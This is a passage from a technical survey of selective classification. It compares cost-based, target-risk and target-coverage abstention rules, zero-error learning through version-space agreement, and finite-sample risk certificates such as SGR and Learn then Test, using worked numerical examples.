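E′ + d(1 − φ′) ≥ E + d(1 − φ), and hence E′ ≥ E + d(φ′ − φ).

Suppose that the rival answers at least as many inputs. Under Chow's rule R is at most d, so

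E′ ≥ Rφ + R(φ′ − φ) = Rφ′.

The rival's selective risk, E′/φ′, is therefore at least R, so the original rule solves the target-coverage problem at φ. If R is strictly below d, a rival that answers more inputs has a selective risk strictly above R, so the original rule also solves the target-risk problem at R.

How targets convert to costs, and vice versa, depends on the distribution, and a target can be too loose to matter. If the two normal classes in Chow's example have means of −2 and +2, a classifier that never abstains has an error rate of only 2.3%, so a target risk of 3.7% has no effect.

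Working out the implied cost is a useful check on a target. In the 8% example, the hospital could prevent about one more mistake by having a radiologist read four more X-rays from the fourth group. If the hospital considers that worthwhile, its target is too high.

Selective risk is an average over the answered cases, so some answers can be much more likely to be wrong than it suggests. Out of 1,000 X-rays, the classifier answers about 706 and gets 56 wrong, a selective risk of 8%. About 106 of those answers come from the fourth group, where each has a 25% chance of being wrong, and they account for 26 of the mistakes. If the hospital wants every answer to have at most an 8% chance of being wrong, it needs a threshold of 8%, the same as under a stated cost of 0.08. Coverage is then 40% and selective risk 2.5%.

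### What a limit on the total cost leaves open

Many of the theorems about learning under a stated cost limit the total cost. Suppose that a theorem guarantees a total cost of at most 0.10 at d = 0.2. The following classifiers all reach exactly that limit:

| Coverage | Cost of refusals | Joint error rate | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 0.04 | 6% | 7.5% |
| 60% | 0.08 | 2% | 3.3% |
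| 50% | 0.10 | 0% | 0% |

The limit rules out a selective risk above 10% and a coverage below 50%, but the designer could still get any of these four classifiers. A company that really loses five times as much from an error as from a refusal has no reason to prefer one over another, but a hospital that has promised its patients an error rate of 5% does have a reason.

Separate limits on risk and coverage are more informative than a limit on total cost at a single rejection cost d. If selective risk is at most 5% and coverage is at least 60%, the formula d − φ(d − R) gives a total cost of at most 0.11 at d = 0.2, and the same two limits give a bound for any other d above 0.05. El-Yaniv and Wiener argue for bounding the two quantities separately because a result for one rejection cost applies only to that cost, whereas knowledge of the whole risk-coverage curve can be used for any of the three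 formulations.

### When the mix of inputs changes

The three formulations can also start with the same rule and then come apart. In the five-group example, a cost of 0.2, a target risk of 5% and a target coverage of 60% all lead the classifier to answer the three easiest groups. Now suppose that the hospital begins to receive more difficult X-rays. The shares of the groups change from 20% each to 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 30%, while the conditional error within each group stays the same. The optimal rules become:

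| What the designer holds fixed | Groups answered | Coverage | Selective risk | Implied cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 0.2 | First three | 40% | 6.25% | 0.2 (stated) |
| Target risk of 5% | First two and half of the third | 30% | 5% | 0.10 |
| Target coverage of 60% | First three and two thirds of the fourth | 60% | 12.5% | 0.25 |

The stated-cost rule does not change, because it compares each input's conditional error with 0.2, and neither number depends on how common the input is. Its coverage still falls by a third, and its selective risk rises above 5%. A designer who fixes the risk at 5% loses half of the original coverage, while fixing coverage at 60% instead raises the risk to two and a half times its original level.

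How well the stated-cost rule has worked depends on why the hospital chose it. If refusals really cost a fifth as much as errors, it still has the lowest total cost, 0.145 against 0.155 for each of the other two. But if the radiologists could barely cope with 400 refusals per 1,000 X-rays, they cannot cope with the 600 they now receive.

The table assumes that the designer notices the change and resets the thresholds. If the threshold stays at 20%, coverage is 40% and selective risk is 6.25%, whatever the reason it was chosen. Continuing to meet a target therefore requires adjusting the threshold, and the data required depends on the target. To restore the target coverage, the designer can count refusals among the new X-rays without knowing any diagnoses. To restore the target risk, the designer needs true labels for some of the new X-rays, or estimates of the conditional errors that are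 still reliable.

| Formulation | What it fixes | What it leaves free | What the designer needs for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated cost | The highest conditional error of any answer | Coverage and selective risk | Conditional errors that are accurate near d |
| Target risk | The average error among answers | Coverage, the highest conditional error and the implied cost | Inputs in the right order, and labelled examples |
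| Target coverage | The share of inputs answered | Selective risk, the highest conditional error and the implied cost | Inputs in the right order, and unlabelled inputs |

The second column describes the ideal rule. When scores are learned and samples are finite, a designer who wants assurance that the true risk meets its target also needs a finite-sample certificate.

### Learning to meet a target

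A target coverage is easier to hit than a target risk. With 1,000 labelled test examples, a measured coverage of 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, or 2.6% of its value. A measured selective risk of 5% on the 600 answered examples has a standard error of 0.9 points, which is 18% of its value.

Pietraszek found a similar difference in experiments with a simple Bayesian classifier on 15 public data sets, using 12 combinations of settings for each. The reject rate on new data was on average 8% higher than requested, in relative terms, with a standard deviation of 19%. For the other problem, where the target was a percentage reduction in the cost of errors, the reduction achieved was on average 31% larger than requested, but with a standard deviation of 118%, so individual results could miss the target badly in either direction.

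Shekhar and colleagues designed a method that keeps the reject rate below its limit with high probability. An earlier method by Christophe Denis and Mohamed Hebiri met the limit only as the number of examples grew without bound. The newer method estimates the posterior probabilities from n labelled examples, then sets the threshold using m unlabelled ones. To allow for bad luck in the sample, it aims below the limit by a margin of

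√(72 ln(4m)/m).

With enough examples, and under assumptions about how smoothly the posterior probability varies, the true reject rate stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − 1/m − 2/n. As both samples grow, the joint error rate approaches the lowest possible for that limit.

With 10,000 unlabelled inputs, the margin is 28 percentage points, so a designer with a limit of 20% could not let the classifier abstain at all. With a million inputs, it is still 3.3 points. The standard error of a 20% reject rate measured on 10,000 inputs is only 0.4 points, so most of the margin comes from the generality of the proof. The method also divides the space of inputs into small cubes, whose number grows exponentially with the number of measurements per input.

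For larger problems, Shekhar and colleagues search for the implied cost. They first train a classifier with a cost of 0.25, halfway between 0 and 0.5, and measure its reject rate on unlabelled inputs. If it abstains too rarely, they lower the cost, and if it abstains too often, they raise it, halving the remaining range each time. This lets them use methods that need a stated cost, such as the hinge loss.

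On the two normal classes with means of −1 and +1, a search for a reject rate of 40% would go as follows, ignoring sampling error:

| Cost tried | Reject rate | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 26.5% | Lower the cost |
| 0.125 | 46.5% | Raise it |
| 0.188 | 35.3% | Lower it |
| 0.156 | 40.5% | Raise it slightly |

The search settles near 0.16. It would fail if the reject rate jumped over the target, as it can in Chow's example of two evenly spread classes. The theorem for this method assumes that no such jump occurs. In a preliminary test on the pima data, with limits from 10% to 60%, the search produced reject rates very close to the limit.

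Franc and colleagues instead learn a score that ranks inputs by the uncertainty of an existing classifier's predictions, so that changing the target requires only a new threshold. Their training loss penalises each mistake according to how many examples the score ranks as at least as uncertain, so a mistake ranked as the safest answer receives the largest penalty. They tested the method with support vector machines on 11 data sets, averaging selective risk over all levels of coverage. On the shuttle data, the average was 1.31% when they ranked inputs by distance from the classifier's decision boundary and 0.24% with the learned score. A classifier that always answered had an error rate of 2.02%.

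### Which inputs a limit on refusals affects

An overall limit on refusals does not control how they are divided between classes. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) show this in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, using Pietraszek's method on the abalone data, where about 8% of the examples are positive. With equal error costs and an overall limit of 10%, the classifier refused 30% of the positive examples and 8% of the negative ones. With a limit of 30%, it refused 73% of the positives and 27% of the negatives.

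If most positive examples look much like negative ones, an optimal rule will refuse many of them, so this is not necessarily a fault in the method. But in a medical test the positives may be the patients who matter most, and a designer who looks only at the overall reject rate would not notice that the classifier refuses most of them.

Guan and colleagues set a separate limit on the reject rate for each class. With both limits at 30%, their classifier rejected 28% of the positives and 29% of the negatives. Their method does not require the costs of the two kinds of error, but the limits the designer chooses still imply something about costs. A low limit for positives and a high one for negatives makes sense only if the designer cares more about getting an answer for the positives.

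### Choices in recent work

Coverage targets have become common where nobody can specify the cost of a refusal. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) limits the abstention rate of a system that decides which of two items should rank higher, because the right cost per refusal is hard to specify.

Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, make the same choice for language models that check scientific claims. Their system breaks a claim into separate conditions, compares each with the evidence and abstains when its confidence is too low. They aim for the lowest selective risk at a given coverage. When designing the rules for combining the conditions, they assume that wrongly supporting a claim costs more than wrongly refuting one, and that abstaining costs nothing. If they minimised total cost under that assumption,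 the system could reach zero by abstaining on every claim, but the coverage constraint requires it to answer some of them.

*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) still uses a stated cost but compares it with the expected regret, the extra loss from having learned from limited data, instead of the whole conditional error. If an X-ray is ambiguous even to the best possible classifier, its conditional error is high but the regret may be small. At a low enough cost, Chow's rule would refuse to classify such an X-ray, whereas the regret-based rule would classify it. The equivalence theorem does not connect these two rules because they rank inputs by different quantities.

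*Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes minimising risk at sufficient coverage and maximising coverage at a target risk as equivalent. This is true when the distribution is known and fixed, because both problems lead to points on the same curve. But if the distribution changes as it does in the five-group example, the two targets lead to different rules.

A third option is to choose a confidence threshold directly. *Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare* (2025) uses confidence-based rejection partly to avoid the complexity of modelling rejection costs. If the confidence scores are accurate probabilities, though, thresholding them is Chow's rule with an unstated rejection cost.

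## Answering only when every consistent hypothesis agrees: guarantees of zero error

The strictest target for selective risk is zero, which is impossible in the five-group example because the labels in every group are noisy. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied the noise-free case, in which a fixed rule determines the label of every input. They assumed that this rule belongs to a known class of candidate rules, or hypotheses. The designer has m labelled examples and does not know which hypothesis is the true rule.

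In this noise-free case, abstaining helps only because a finite sample leaves some labels undetermined. El-Yaniv and Wiener call it "perfect learning" when a classifier's selective risk is zero with certainty for every distribution of inputs.

### Why unanimity is safe, and why nothing safer answers more

The version space is the set of hypotheses in the class that label every training example correctly. El-Yaniv and Wiener's consistent selective strategy labels an input when every hypothesis in the version space gives it the same label, and abstains otherwise.

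This strategy never makes a mistake. The true rule labels every training example correctly, so it is in the version space. If all the hypotheses there agree on an input, they agree with the true rule.

No other error-free strategy has higher coverage. Suppose another strategy answers a new input x on which two consistent hypotheses disagree. Its answer contradicts at least one of them, h. Given the sample, h could still be the true rule, and the distribution could consist mostly of inputs already in the sample, with x turning up occasionally. The same sample could then occur, and the strategy would give x the same answer, which would be wrong. An error-free strategy can therefore answer only inputs that the consistent strategy also answers.

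The simplest example is a cut-off on a line. Let the measurement x be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the label be positive when x is at or above an unknown cut-off. If the highest negative example is at 0.42 and the lowest positive one at 0.44, every cut-off between them fits the sample. An input at 0.60 must be positive, but one at 0.43 could have either label, so the classifier abstains between 0.42 and 0.44.

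On average, the nearest example on each side of the true cut-off is about 1/(m + 1) away, so the gap contains about 2/(m + 1) of the inputs, or 2% with 99 examples. In about 4% of samples of this size, however, the gap contains more than 5% of the inputs. A guarantee about coverage must therefore allow for some chance of failure, even though zero error is certain.

A classifier that always answers could place its cut-off in the middle of the gap and would be wrong on about 0.5% of inputs on average. Out of 1,000 new inputs, the error-free strategy refuses 20 to prevent 5 mistakes, which is worthwhile only if a refusal is less than a quarter as bad as a mistake.

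### How much coverage the sample guarantees

For a class of N hypotheses, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the strategy's coverage satisfies

φ ≥ 1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

If the hypotheses in a set disagree with one another on more than a share s of the inputs, they can all remain in the version space only if every training example falls outside the region where they disagree. This has probability at most (1 − s)^m. There are at most 2^N such sets, so the probability that any such set remains in full is at most 2^N(1 − s)^m. Setting this equal to δ and using 1 − s ≤ e^(−s) gives the bound.

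With 100 hypotheses, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed coverage is 92.8%. The standard bound for a consistent classifier that always answers limits the error rate to (ln N + ln(1/δ))/m, or 0.8%. The coverage bound weakens much faster as N grows. For a million hypotheses, it guarantees no coverage until the sample exceeds about 693,000 examples, while the standard bound gives an error rate below 2% with 1,000.

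The dependence on N cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. El-Yaniv and Wiener show this with a class in which each hypothesis labels a single input positive and all the others negative. Each negative example then eliminates only one hypothesis. Until the positive input has been seen, any unseen input could be positive, so a classifier guaranteed to make no errors must abstain on all of them, even though labeling every input negative would be wrong about only one.

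Cut-offs on a line form an infinite class, so the bound for N hypotheses does not cover them, yet the strategy works well there. For straight lines in the plane, it can fail completely. El-Yaniv and Wiener place the inputs on two arcs that bulge towards each other, with the true line running between them. Because the arcs curve, for any new point some line can separate it from its neighbours on the same arc and still label every training example correctly. The consistent lines therefore disagree on every new input, and the coverage is exactly zero, however large the sample. Ordinary learning is easy on the same data, since a standard bound puts the error rate of any line that fits 10,000 examples below 0.7%, with 95% confidence.

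The difficulty comes from the arrangement of the inputs. For linear classifiers, only the examples at the corners of each class's cloud of points restrict the version space. On the arcs every example is a corner. If the inputs come from a mixture of a fixed number of normal distributions, most examples lie inside the clouds, and the number of corners grows only like a power of log m. El-Yaniv and Wiener use this to prove that the uncovered share shrinks at least as fast as a constant times

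(log m)^(D²) / m,

where D is the number of measurements per input and the constant depends on δ. Coverage therefore tends to 100%, but the bound can be very loose. Leaving out the constant, it falls below 1 only after about 5,500 examples for two measurements and about 25 trillion for three.

### A test for linear classifiers

The classifier can check whether all hypotheses in the version space agree on a new input without listing them. It adds the input to the training set with a positive label and checks whether some linear classifier still separates the two classes, then repeats the check with a negative label. If both enlarged samples are separable, consistent hypotheses disagree about the input and the classifier abstains. If only one is, the classifier outputs the label that kept the sample separable. Each new input needs only two separability checks, and fast algorithms exist for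 these.

The same test can improve any other rejector on noise-free data. When all consistent hypotheses agree, their answer is certain to be right, so the classifier should give it even if its confidence score is low. El-Yaniv and Wiener report that this improved the usual rejector for linear classifiers, which abstains near the decision boundary.

The test also shows that a classifier from a flexible class may abstain on nearly every input. A linear classifier can fit any labels if there are no more examples than measurements and no example is redundant. Both enlarged samples will then almost always be separable, which makes the classifier abstain. A neural network that can fit arbitrary labels has the same problem.

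### Counting votes instead of requiring unanimity

A rule that requires unanimity abstains whether one consistent hypothesis disagrees with the rest or the hypotheses split evenly. In the cut-off example, nine tenths of the consistent cut-offs give the same label to an input one tenth of the way into the gap, and that label is wrong only about 10% of the time. El-Yaniv and Wiener accept some errors to gain coverage by answering a random share of the disputed inputs. With 99 examples, answering a random half of the gap produces about 25 mistakes per 10,000 inputs, while answering the half nearest the edges, where the cut-offs agree most, produces about 12.

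Freund, Mansour and Schapire (2004), in *Generalization bounds for averaged classifiers*, proved the separate limits on errors and refusals mentioned earlier for a voting method that does not need a perfect hypothesis. Every hypothesis votes with weight

exp(−η × its error rate on the training examples),

where η is a number that the designer sets. At η = 70, each extra percentage point of training error halves a hypothesis's weight. The classifier takes the logarithm of the ratio between the total weights for the two labels, divides it by η, and abstains if the result is too close to zero.

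Those limits were about 2ε and 5ε, where ε is the error rate of the best hypothesis. Both are shares of all inputs, so the limit on selective risk is 2ε/(1 − 5ε). This is 2.1% for ε = 1%, but 40% for ε = 10%.

The factor of 2 is unavoidable for this method. Suppose that all the hypotheses are right except on the same fraction 2ε of inputs, where each is wrong slightly more than half the time, independently of the others. Each hypothesis then has an error rate of about ε, but the majority is wrong on nearly all of those inputs, so its error rate is about 2ε. Voting can also reduce error. Freund and colleagues describe a case where the best hypothesis has an error rate of 12.5% and the rest 25%, but the rest make their mistakes on different inputs, so the vote is almost always right.

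The bound on mistakes does not depend on the number of hypotheses, because a class that is too rich for the sample produces near-ties, which make the method refuse more often. The bound on refusals does depend on this number, and with 100 hypotheses, δ = 0.05 and a middle choice of the method's settings, it applies only from about 91 million examples. Freund and colleagues suggest counting refusals on unlabelled inputs instead. When a perfect hypothesis exists, their bounds improve more slowly with the sample size than El-Yaniv and Wiener's.

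### Noisy labels

Perfect learning assumes noise-free labels, which is likely to be the first of its assumptions to fail. Two patients with identical X-rays but different diagnoses are enough to violate it. The failure is obvious when no hypothesis fits the sample and the version space is empty, but it can also go unnoticed. Suppose the true cut-off is 0.43, the two highest negative examples are at 0.41 and 0.42, and someone mislabels the one at 0.42 as positive. Cut-offs between 0.41 and 0.42 still fit the sample, so the classifier labels everything above 0.42 positive and is wrong between 0.42 and 0.43.

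When the data are noisy, no strategy can guarantee zero error. El-Yaniv and Wiener set a weaker goal in *Agnostic Selective Classification* (2011). On every input it answers, the classifier should give the same label as the hypothesis in the class with the lowest true error rate. "Agnostic" means that no hypothesis has to be perfect. Wiener and El-Yaniv extended the analysis in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* (2015).

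The best hypothesis may not have the lowest error rate on the training examples, but it is unlikely to be far behind. The strategy therefore keeps every hypothesis whose training error is within a margin of the lowest, and answers only where all of these agree. The margin is

4√((2V ln(2em/V) + ln(8/δ)) / m),

where e is about 2.718 and V is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which its hypotheses can give every combination of labels. V is 1 for cut-offs on a line and 3 for straight lines in the plane. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, the set contains the best hypothesis, and every answer then matches it.

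Suppose the inputs are again uniform, the true cut-off is 0.5 and noise flips each label with probability 10%. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 21 percentage points. Moving the cut-off by a distance s raises the error rate by 0.8s, so every cut-off within about 0.26 of the best one is kept, and the classifier abstains on about 52% of inputs. With a million examples it abstains on about 6%. Without noise, it would abstain on only 0.02% of inputs after 10,000 examples.

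These refusals do not reduce the error rate. Every input has a conditional error of 10%, so the selective risk is 10% at any coverage. Answering every input with the best-fitting cut-off would give almost exactly the same error rate. The guarantee is that the answers match those of the best hypothesis, which may be poor. If the class contains only straight lines and the true pattern is curved, all the lines that fit well can agree on a wrong answer. For this reason, Chen (2017) asks in the course notes *Selective Prediction* whether the best hypothesis is the right benchmark.

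### The disagreement coefficient and the computational obstacle

The coverage under noise depends on how widely the near-best hypotheses disagree. We can measure this by taking all the hypotheses that differ from the best one on at most a share r of the inputs, finding the share of inputs on which at least two of them disagree, and dividing it by r. The largest value over all r is the disagreement coefficient, θ. It comes from active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) describes how θ governs the number of labels needed by algorithms that query only inputs on which hypotheses disagree.

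For cut-offs on a line, θ is 2, since moving the cut-off by up to r in either direction puts a fraction 2r of the inputs in dispute. On the two arcs, θ is infinite, because lines that each cut off a tiny piece can together put every input in dispute. According to *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025), researchers have analysed θ only under additional assumptions, even for linear classifiers.

The coverage theorem also requires that hypotheses with nearly the best error rate give nearly the same labels as the best one. If the share of inputs on which they differ is at most B times the difference in error rates, coverage is at least

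1 − 2Bθ × margin.

In the noisy example, where B is 1.25 and θ is 2, the theorem guarantees 88% coverage with a million examples but guarantees no coverage with 10,000.

To decide whether to abstain on an input, the classifier must also find two hypotheses: the one with the lowest training error and the best-fitting one that labels the input differently. It abstains if their training errors differ by no more than the margin. Wiener and El-Yaniv call this difference the "disbelief index". It extends the separability test to noisy data, but for linear classifiers with noisy labels, even approximating the lowest training error is computationally hard in general.

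They therefore use support vector machines as a stand-in in their experiments, an approximation the theorem does not cover. To force the opposite label on a new input, they add it to the training set with that label and ten times the weight of all the other examples combined. They take the median of the index over 11 resampled training sets to make it more stable, and abstain first on the inputs where it is lowest.

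The index ranked inputs better than distance from the decision boundary on five of six medical data sets, each with 100 training examples, and equally well on the sixth, hepatitis. On pima, rejecting by distance never brought the selective risk below 8%, while rejecting by the index brought it to zero as coverage fell. These results support the index as a confidence score, though it takes much longer to compute than the distance.

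Balsubramani (2016), in *Learning to Abstain from Binary Prediction*, calls earlier methods with error guarantees "overly conservative by design". The paper's method starts from several classifiers whose error rates have known upper limits and compares their answers on unlabelled inputs. For each permitted abstention rate, it finds the rule with the lowest joint error rate that the limits can guarantee, whatever the true labels are.

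For example, suppose two binary classifiers each have an error rate of at most 10% and disagree on 20% of inputs. Exactly one of them is wrong on each disputed input, so their error rates already add up to the maximum of 20%. Neither can be wrong where they agree, and abstaining on the disputed inputs leaves no errors. If the limits were 11% instead, both could be wrong on 1% of inputs, and the selective risk could reach 1.25%. Guarantees of this kind therefore depend on how accurately the error rates are estimated.

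### When an adversary chooses some of the inputs

Perfect learning's coverage guarantee requires new inputs to come from the same distribution as the examples, but its proof of zero error works for any input, even one that an adversary has chosen. Recent theory builds on this with a model that Goel, Hanneke, Moran and Shetty introduced in 2023. Inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner sees the correct label after each. Most come from a fixed distribution, but an adversary can insert others, and the learner doesn't know which. Every mistake counts against the learner, but a refusal counts only if the input came from the fixed distribution.

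The consistent strategy still makes no mistakes in this model. With cut-offs and uniform inputs, it refuses fewer than 20 of the first 10,000 ordinary inputs on average, and correctly labelled insertions can only narrow the gap between the cut-offs that remain consistent. On the two arcs it still refuses everything. Allowing a few mistakes solves this. In *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) measure how much uncertainty would remain in the version space after each possible label. Their learner abstains if both labels would leave a lot of uncertainty, and otherwise predicts the label that would leave more. Each mistake then removes a fixed fraction of the uncertainty, which limits the number of mistakes.

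If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, it makes at most V ln(1 + T)/ln(4/3) mistakes in T rounds and, on average, refuses at most two ordinary inputs. For straight lines in the plane and a million inputs, it makes at most 144 mistakes, even on the two arcs.

A learner that doesn't know the distribution does much worse. Edelman and Goel (2026) proved in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that its mistakes and wrongful refusals together must grow at least in proportion to √T for some classes, even with a VC dimension of 1. Yu and Blanchard (2026) showed in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* that the total can still grow more slowly than T for every class with a finite VC dimension, if the adversary fixes its insertions in advance. For the same kind of adversary, Blanchard and colleagues found that the best possible trade-off is about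 T^α mistakes against V·T^(1−α) wrongful refusals, up to constants, for any 0 ≤ α < 1.

All these results assume noise-free labels. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, allows random label noise together with inserted inputs, but proves guarantees only for cut-offs on an interval.

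## Certifying a threshold: a stated error rate for a trained network

Requiring all consistent hypotheses to agree is impractical for a large neural network, which would abstain on nearly every input. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives a weaker guarantee that also holds with noisy labels. Its method, selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), leaves the trained network unchanged and searches for a confidence threshold at which selective risk is below a stated target with high probability. SGR therefore solves the target-risk problem using a finite sample instead of a known distribution.

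### What goes in

The user supplies five things:

- a trained network
- a confidence score for its answers
- a calibration sample, meaning labelled examples that played no part in training
- a target for selective risk
- a permitted failure probability, δ

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested two confidence scores. The first, softmax response, comes from the last layer of a classification network, which usually produces a positive number for each class. These softmax outputs add up to 1, and softmax response is the largest of them. SGR uses the score only to rank inputs, so the score need not be an accurate probability.

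The second score uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of the network and is normally used only during training. The method runs the network on the same input many times with dropout active in the last fully connected layer, then measures the variance of the output for the most probable class. A high variance means low confidence.

The two scores gave almost identical risk-coverage curves on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection of small photographs with 100 classes. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, softmax response was much better. At 60% coverage, its error rate was 10%, compared with more than 20% for the dropout score. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore used softmax response in the rest of their experiments.

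### From a count of errors to a bound

Suppose that at some threshold the network answers n calibration inputs and gets k of them wrong. If its true selective risk were b, the probability of k or fewer errors would be

Σ C(n, j) bʲ(1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ, with j running from 0 to k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j inputs out of n. This probability falls as b rises. The upper bound on the risk is the value of b at which it equals δ. If the true risk were higher than that, a result this good would have had a probability below δ. Statisticians call this the Clopper-Pearson bound. It is exact for counts of errors, whereas simpler formulas such as Hoeffding's inequality give looser bounds.

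With no errors, only the first term remains, so (1 − b)ⁿ = δ and

n = ln δ / ln(1 − b).

For a risk of 2% and a confidence of 99.9%, this gives 6.908/0.0202, or 342 answered inputs after rounding up. Each error raises the number:

| Errors among the answers | Answers needed to certify 2% | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 342 | 0% |
| 1 | 458 | 0.22% |
| 2 | 557 | 0.36% |
| 3 | 649 | 0.46% |
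| 17 | about 1,700 | 1.0% |

A designer should plan for more than the minimum of 342 answers, because a network with a true selective risk of 1% has only a 3% chance of giving that many without a mistake. It needs about 1,700 answers for a roughly even chance of passing the 2% test.

These numbers include only answered inputs. At 20% coverage, the designer has to label about 1,710 inputs to obtain 342 answers. Tightening the target from 2% to 1% at 99.9% confidence raises the minimum from 342 answers to 688. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% at a 2% target adds fewer answers, increasing the minimum from 149 to 342.

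### Searching for the threshold

SGR sorts the calibration inputs by confidence score and finds a threshold by binary search. With 5,000 inputs, it first tries the threshold at which the network answers the most confident 2,500. It counts the errors among them and calculates the bound. If the bound is below the target, it tries a lower threshold, at which the network answers 3,750 inputs. Otherwise it tries a higher one, at which the network answers 1,250. The search takes ⌈log₂ m⌉ steps, where m is the number of calibration inputs and the brackets mean rounding up, which gives 13 steps for 5,000 inputs and 15 for 25,000.

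Each step is another chance for a lucky sample to make a bad threshold look good. SGR therefore divides δ by the number of steps and uses the smaller value in every bound, so that the probabilities of failure at each step add up to at most δ. This loosens the bound only modestly because the bound depends on the logarithm of δ. If none of the answers is wrong, the minimum number of answers needed to certify a 2% error rate rises from 342 to 469 with 5,000 calibration inputs, and to 476 with 25,000.

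The printed algorithm returns the last threshold it tried and that threshold's bound, which can be above the target, so the user has to check it. The short published proof treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although the search chooses it based on earlier results on the same labels. Later methods avoid this problem by listing the thresholds beforehand.

### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

Geifman and El-Yaniv split each data set's validation images into a calibration half and a test half, each with about 5,000 images for CIFAR and 25,000 for ImageNet. They set δ to 0.001. The table shows some of their results, for a VGG-16 network on CIFAR and a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet. In the top-5 task, an answer counts as right if the true label is among the network's five most probable classes.

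| Task | Target | Published bound | Bound recalculated from the formula | Test risk | Test coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.99% | 1.5% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2% | 1.99% | 2.5% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2% | 1.97% | 3.1% | 1.87% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 9.98% | 11.5% | 9.38% | 59.5% |
| ImageNet, top-1 | 2% | 1.99% | 2.3% | 1.64% | 25.9% |
| ImageNet, top-1 | 10% | 10.0% | 10.6% | 9.88% | 65.0% |
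| ImageNet, top-5 | 2% | 2.00% | 2.3% | 1.89% | 59.4% |

Test risk was below the target in all 38 reported combinations of task, network and target, but coverage varied widely. At a 2% target, the network classified 85% of the CIFAR-10 images but only 21% of the CIFAR-100 images.

The published bounds are tighter than the formula allows. In the first row, the network answered about 3,911 calibration images and got about 31 wrong. If its true risk were 0.99%, it would make that few errors about 12% of the time, but the permitted maximum is 0.1%. Solving the equation with the corrected δ gives the figures in the fourth column, all of which exceed their targets. The best-known claim is a 2% top-5 error on ImageNet, guaranteed with 99.9% probability at almost 60% coverage. The guaranteed error should be about 2.3%. Guaranteeing 2% would require a stricter threshold, which would lower coverage.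 The method is unaffected, and the test results suggest that the thresholds were good.

### What the certificate promises

The true selective risk is at or below the certified bound with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration sample. The bound then holds as long as new inputs come from the same distribution as that sample.

The bound limits the average error rate over answered inputs, so it doesn't cap the risk of a single answer or the error rate within a group of patients. A hospital that wants a guarantee for each of ten groups needs ten separate certificates. If it divides δ = 0.001 equally among them, it needs at least 456 error-free answers per group to certify an error rate of at most 2%.

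The certificate also does not guarantee a minimum coverage, although a designer can bound coverage separately by counting how many calibration inputs the network answers. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) gives a single certificate for both selective risk and the probability of answering.

A bad confidence score lowers coverage but doesn't invalidate the certificate, because the binomial bound depends only on the errors among the answers. If the score were random, the CIFAR-10 network would have its ordinary error rate of about 6.5% at every threshold. Almost no threshold would then pass a 2% test, and the network should abstain on everything.

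Even a perfect score cannot avoid some refusals. Let μ be the error rate without abstention, α the target risk and φ the coverage. At most αφ of all inputs can be answered wrongly, and at most 1 − φ can be mistakes that a refusal prevents. Hence μ ≤ αφ + 1 − φ, and the reject rate is at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α).

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) recommends calculating this minimum refusal rate before trying to certify anything. For the CIFAR-10 network at a 2% target, the minimum is 4.6%, whereas SGR refused 15.3% of the test images. Language models answering questions from NQ Open, a set of real search queries, had an average error rate of 80%, so a 10% target would require refusing at least 78% of the questions.

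Finally, the certificate depends on what the labels count as an error. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) examines this for models that translate questions into database queries, where the method of marking a query right or wrong affects the reported risk.

### Later certificates that hold with high probability

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. Its guarantee, like SGR's, limits selective risk with high probability. The designer lists the thresholds before looking at the calibration labels, then tests, for each one, the hypothesis that its risk exceeds the target. For classification, the test uses the same binomial probability as SGR.

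One version of the method needs no correction for testing many thresholds. It tests them from strictest to loosest, each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. It can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. So 342 error-free answers are again enough in the example with a 2% target. At the strictest thresholds, the network may answer too few inputs to pass even without any errors, so an implementation has to skip those thresholds.

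*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) compares Learn then Test with a simple, uncertified rule that picks the lowest threshold at which the measured accuracy reaches the target. The models in the study choose among options that a program supplies and return a probability for each. Across repeated calibration samples, the simple rule missed the target too often in 147 of 190 evaluations, and Learn then Test did so in none. The simple rule stops where the measured risk just meets the target, so the true risk is about as likely to be above the target as below it.

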